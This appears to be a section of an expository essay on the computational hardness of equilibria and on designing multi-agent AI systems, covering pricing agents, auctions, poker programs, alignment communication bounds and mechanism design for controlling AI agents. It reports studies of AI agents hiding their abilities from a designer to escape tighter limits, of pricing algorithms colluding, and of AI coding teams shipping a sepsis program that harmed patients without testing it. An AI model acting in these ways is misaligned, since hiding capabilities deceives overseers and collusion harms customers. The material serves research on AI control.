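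In *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria*, Anagnostides and Zheng (September 2026) showed that with many agents, information-value-free equilibria are hard to compute even centrally. Finding one to within a small constant error is PPAD-complete, even if each agent interacts with at most three others. In games without such structure, any algorithm needs exponentially many payoff queries, so no form of learning can be fast.

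The proof adds a forecasting contest to a hard game. Each agent also predicts its neighbours' actions and earns more for accurate predictions. In a correlated equilibrium, an agent's forecast must use everything its recommendation reveals about its neighbours. If the recommendation has no value, that forecast is hardly better than a fixed one, so the recommendation reveals almost nothing about the neighbours' actions. The agents therefore act almost independently, and their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

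Hartline and colleagues conclude that a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would also ban learning that makes full use of experience. They concede that their games are worst cases and that actual price competition may be easier. Anagnostides and Zheng point out that some common no-regret algorithms reach the coarse version of the equilibrium. They also cite work from 2026 in which such algorithms converge to competitive prices with two sellers.

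### Regret in language-model agents

Language models have no guaranteed bound on regret, so researchers must measure how well they learn. In the October 2026 pricing experiments, Bichler and colleagues found that the models earned more than standard learners that saw only their own profits, because the models adapted faster. Most of this advantage disappeared against algorithms that also used the rival's prices.

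*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) tested eleven models, all since superseded, as sellers competing with three rule-based rivals for 24 simulated customers. The models had to learn what each customer wanted. The most profitable, Claude Opus 4.6, earned $2,976, less than a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight would have made. Thompson sampling, a standard learning algorithm, earned $1,426 and beat nine of the 21 model configurations. The perfect-hindsight benchmark is stricter than the one usually used to measure regret, because the ideal seller can change its offer every round, so even an agent with no regret in the usual sense could fall far short of it.

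Ahmed and colleagues split the shortfall into sales the model lost and sales it made too cheaply. More reasoning effort reduced the lost sales but increased the underpricing. It still raised GPT-5.4's profit from $266 to $1,936. Halfway through, some customers' preferences changed without notice. Two of the models that had learned fastest before the change, GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, were among the slowest to adapt afterwards.

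*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (July 2026) cites experiments in which the average regret of off-the-shelf models did not shrink when payoffs changed arbitrarily. It proposes training models to minimise swap regret directly, but analyses only a very small network.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (March 2026) argues that models eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if they update their beliefs about one another and learn to respond well. This gives a designer little reassurance, because both competitive and high prices can be equilibria of a repeated game.

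The earliest of these studies, *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), found no-regret behaviour in several models on standard learning problems and games. It measured ordinary regret but not swap regret, which it left to later work, so its results are evidence of coarse correlated equilibria at most.

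## What worst-case hardness means for deployed systems

The computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked that if a laptop cannot find an equilibrium, neither can the market. A computer can simulate a market or a fleet of learning robots step by step, because each agent does only a modest amount of computing and exchanges messages with the others. If the agents always reached a Nash equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast algorithm for finding one. Unless PPAD = P, no such algorithm exists, so in some games the agents cannot reach an equilibrium in a reasonable time.

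Hamilton and colleagues mention an older, almost opposite view in economics, that decentralised markets reach efficient allocations that no central mechanism could feasibly compute. Both views can be right if the central computer lacks information. A laptop cannot imitate leasing firms without data on their costs. With that data, it can compute whatever the firms can compute together, in about the same total number of steps.

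Jain's argument is sound for games in general but weak for any particular game. The warehouse may not be one of the hard cases. Its robots may get close enough to an equilibrium for the operator's purposes, or do useful work while far from one. If agents cannot reach a Nash equilibrium, that is a reason not to predict that they will, but it does not show that the system will work badly.

### Adding noise to a hard game

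Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some contrived inputs. An adversary picks the input, and the theorist then changes every number slightly at random and measures the average running time. By this measure, the simplex method takes polynomial time. Its bad inputs are therefore isolated, and real data, which contain some noise, should almost never match one.

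Finding a Nash equilibrium fails the same test. If noise changes each payoff by at most σ, it changes an agent's gain from deviating by at most 2σ, because that gain is the difference between two payoffs. An exact equilibrium of the noisy game is therefore a 2σ-approximate equilibrium of the original. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that even a 1/r-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find with r actions per agent, so noise of up to 1/(2r) does not make the problem easy unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

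In 2020 Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein extended the result to noise that does not shrink as the game grows. They built a random zero-sum game into the hard instances, whose equilibria spread over many actions even with the noise. They could not rely on approximation being hard, because the sampling algorithm finds equilibria with a fixed error in quasi-polynomial time.

Completely random games, by contrast, are usually easy to solve. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta showed in 2007 that if every payoff in a two-agent game is drawn independently at random, there is very probably an equilibrium in which each agent uses only a few actions, and a short search finds it. Payoffs in a warehouse follow from floor plans and contracts, so they are neither random nor chosen by an adversary. None of these theorems establishes how hard such games are, so a designer has to find out by trying to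 solve them.

### An auction that depended on an NP-complete problem

In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed spectrum to mobile carriers. The stations that stayed on air had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. Deciding whether a set of stations fits is a form of graph colouring, which is NP-complete. The FCC needed an answer every time it quoted a station a new price.

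Neil Newman, Alexandre Fréchette and Kevin Leyton-Brown described the solver, SATFC, in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*. Its developers tuned eight complementary algorithms on simulated auctions. SATFC ran these algorithms in parallel and reused partial solutions from similar problems. In their simulations, it solved more than 95% of the problems within the time allowed. The auction itself raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters.

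The rules also limited the damage from the remaining problems. The auction lowered a station's price only if the solver found channels for that station alongside all those that had already dropped out. If the solver ran out of time, the price froze and the Commission bought the station's rights at that price. A timeout could therefore cost money, but it never left a station without a channel. The owner of a single station still did best by staying in as long as the price exceeded the station's value to them. VCG does not tolerate unsolved problems in this way, because its payments depend on the exact optimum.

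Worst cases matter more when someone who benefits from a solver's failure can choose its input. A station gained when the solver timed out, but its owner could do little to cause a timeout because the Commission had published the interference constraints in advance. A solver tuned on past auctions would be less reliable if bidders could write their own constraints.

### Poker on both sides of the line

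Complexity classes are a poor guide to what programs have achieved in poker. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so finding an equilibrium takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree for no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus computed an approximate equilibrium of a simplified version of the game and refined it during play. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, winning an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger compulsory bet).

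Finding a Nash equilibrium in a six-player game is intractable in the worst case. Brown and Sandholm's poker program Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, using a method that is not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium when there are more than two players. It still beat professionals over 10,000 hands in 2019, after eight days of training on one 64-core server.

Even an exact equilibrium strategy would not have protected Pluribus from losing at six-player poker, because the other players might have followed different equilibria. Suppose several robots on a circular track each want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each robot takes its position from a different even spacing, they may end up side by side. The poker results show that programs can play well without an equilibrium guarantee, but not that a designer can predict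 what several such programs will do together.

### What good solvers leave untouched

Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (November 2026) that few real-world problems still require P = NP, apart from breaking codes. He also predicted that no version of the algorithm that refuted ETH will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical satisfiability solvers. That method guesses values for variables and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new clause that rules out the combination responsible, which can eliminate many later guesses. It benefits from the structure of practical formulas, whereas the new algorithm brings no gain at practical sizes.

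Fortnow's observation is encouraging for designers whose problem is in NP, such as choosing which jobs to fund from a fixed budget. It is less relevant to problems in harder classes, such as ensuring that every equilibrium meets a temporal goal. Planning for two robots with separate observations is harder still, because the equivalent formula can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem.

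### How many messages agreement takes

Some limits concern communication, so faster solvers do not help. Aran Nayebi proposed such a limit for AI alignment in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and revised it in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). In his model, N agents, some of them human, consider M tasks. Each task has D possible states and an objective that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different priors and different partial knowledge of the state. They exchange messages until, for each task, any two agents' expected values of the objective differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

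Nayebi's main theorem states that for some objectives and priors, every protocol must exchange at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. The agents in the model are perfectly rational and honest and have unlimited computing power, and Nayebi argues that real conditions can only make agreement harder. He concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable".

The formula does not support such a strong conclusion unless M is enormous. With ten objectives, fifty agents and ε = 0.01, it gives about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, ignoring the constant. A million objectives would take about 2 gigabytes. The bound becomes prohibitive only for much larger M, such as when every possible state of the world has its own objective. Nayebi's protocol for reaching agreement has a far larger bound, on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. For the same ten-objective example with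 δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 3 × 10²¹.

The factor N² is also doubtful. The proof in the 2025 version adds up the communication required for every pair of agents, but agents can relay information. Suppose fifty robots each hold a number between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average. Each robot can send its number to a central computer, rounded to the nearest 0.005, and the computer can send back the average, rounded the same way. Every robot then knows the average to within 0.005, so no two estimates differ by more than 0.01. This takes 100 messages of eight bits each, or 800 bits, while the formula gives about 16,600 bits for one objective. Other objectives may be harder to relay, but adding up pairs does not prove that they are.

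Nayebi also proves a bound that grows with D, which can be exponentially large. This bound applies only to protocols that first construct a common prior in a particular way and in which each bit has a limited effect on the agents' beliefs. All these bounds also assume that the agents share the objective function and differ only in their beliefs. They do not cover conflicts of interest, such as when two robots agree on how much a plan is worth to the operator but one of them has no reason to carry it out.

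### Teams that do worse than one agent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' incentives: miscoordination, where agents with compatible aims fail to act together; conflict, where agents' aims clash; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not. Its seven risk factors include unequal information and the inability to make credible commitments, but not computational hardness. Two sets of experiments from 2026 suggest that many failures have simpler causes than computational hardness.

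Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 patients brings the average to $1,445.

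Teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview agents caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A designer therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

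Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. Across models, a single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 once they controlled for these behaviours. The behaviours explained the advantage less well on the news task. Peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification.

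Testing a program on labelled patients is not computationally hard. The manager had divided the job into eight parts but assigned no coder responsibility for the safety of the whole program. The designer can fix this failure in assigning objectives without solving a harder problem.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different users in 77 scenarios with shared resources. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent running jobs on a shared computing budget. Choosing the most valuable jobs is a knapsack-like problem, but these instances were small enough to solve exactly by trying every combination. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everybody reached 64% of the optimum. Separate agents reached 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

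Larger teams did worse partly because most of their members did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of agents in teams of four acted at least once, compared with 25% in teams of sixteen. Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent when they were given a leader with no jobs of its own and instructions to rank the work by value. When agents arranged group orders and bookings, the agent making the purchase often received an important request too late. Blocking the purchase until that agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for rerunning them without this change.

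These remedies assign responsibility and provide timely information, but add little computation. Still, the experiments do not rule out a role for computational hardness. Even the single agent fell well short of an optimum that brute force could find, though this may be partly because it had to infer each job's value from what users wrote. Paliskara and colleagues also chose requests that a current model can handle individually, so they did not test what happens when the underlying problem is too hard for anyone. And agents that put their own users first might miss the highest total value even with unlimited computing power.

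Copies of one model can also fail because they are too similar. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that agents given the same traffic warning kept avoiding the emptier road. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, but no agent did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), giving nine agents different numbers instead of the same one markedly changed how well they used two services but hardly changed the overall rate of requests to each service. Different inputs break the symmetry between identical agents, as a mediator's private recommendations do at a crossing.

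### Mechanisms for agents nobody fully understands

In late 2026 mechanism design attracted attention as a way to control AI agents. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports "Reverse Game Theory" Push to Keep AI Agents in Check* (2026) summarises the argument that if nobody can understand a model well enough to guarantee its values, designers can try to set incentives that reward good behaviour, whatever the model's internal workings.

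Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, model an agent whose preferences and abilities are both unknown, and who can hide an ability but not fake one. A designer tests the agent and then decides what it may do. If more capable agents are less biased, they are given more freedom when they show what they can do, and the designer does as well as if it had known each agent's preferences and abilities. If more capable agents are more biased, they hide their abilities to avoid tighter limits, and the designer can do no better than give every agent the same permissions.

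With several agents, the designer can also reward each for predicting what the others report. Bergemann and colleagues show that such rewards can induce any outcome if they are free and unlimited and the agents hold sufficiently different beliefs about one another. Computing the rewards is a separate problem. The linear programs for automated mechanism design need a short list of types, but here an agent's type includes its beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and so on without end.

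Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026) argue for intervening earlier, when people choose the model, prompt and tools for the agents that will represent them. Each person's choices affect how well other people's choices work, so this stage is itself a game in which a mediator could help. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to act, then earn or lose money according to their contributions. The researchers applied it to tasks including mathematics, finance and hardware design.

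### What a designer can do instead

A designer can restrict the game until it becomes tractable, for example by giving each warehouse robot its own area. This makes the system less flexible, and if two robots meet in an aisle anyway, a proof that assumes separate areas no longer applies.

Alternatively, the designer can look for rules that work in every coarse correlated equilibrium, as the best congestion taxes do. Such rules come with a worst-case guarantee, but it may be far from the optimum. The guarantee also holds only if the agents have low regret, which the operator can require of the leased robots' software but cannot assume of language models.

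It is often easier to check one design than to find the best. In the game of cooperation and safety, let a be the probability that both agents cooperate, and b and c the probabilities that only the row agent or only the column agent does. Average welfare is then

6 + 2a − 3b − 3c.

In a correlated equilibrium, an agent told to cooperate must get at least the 3 it could get by playing safe, which requires a ≥ 3b for the row agent and a ≥ 3c for the column agent. Adding these gives 2a ≥ 3b + 3c, so welfare is at least 6 in every correlated equilibrium, including every Nash equilibrium. The operator can establish this bound without computing any equilibrium.

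This check doesn't guarantee an optimal design, and it can reject a good one because the worst correlated equilibrium may be worse than any Nash equilibrium. It is also impractical for large fleets. Checking only the Nash equilibria would be more precise, but it is intractable in general. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game for a formula with n variables, suppose we raise each agent's payoff from 0.001 to 2n when both choose the default action. The default outcome is now the good equilibrium, and every solution of the formula gives a worse equilibrium in which each agent gets n − 1. Confirming that no bad equilibrium exists therefore requires proving that the formula has no solution.

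Simulation works for any kind of game, but it gives up the guarantee. If a hazard arises in one run in a million, 10,000 independent runs will miss it 99% of the time. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. Cost also limits the number of runs. Running a team of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios processes about 3.4 billion tokens. The simulated fleet must also resemble the real one, including in how many agents are copies of the same model, because agents that each respond sensibly to a traffic warning can still all choose the same road.
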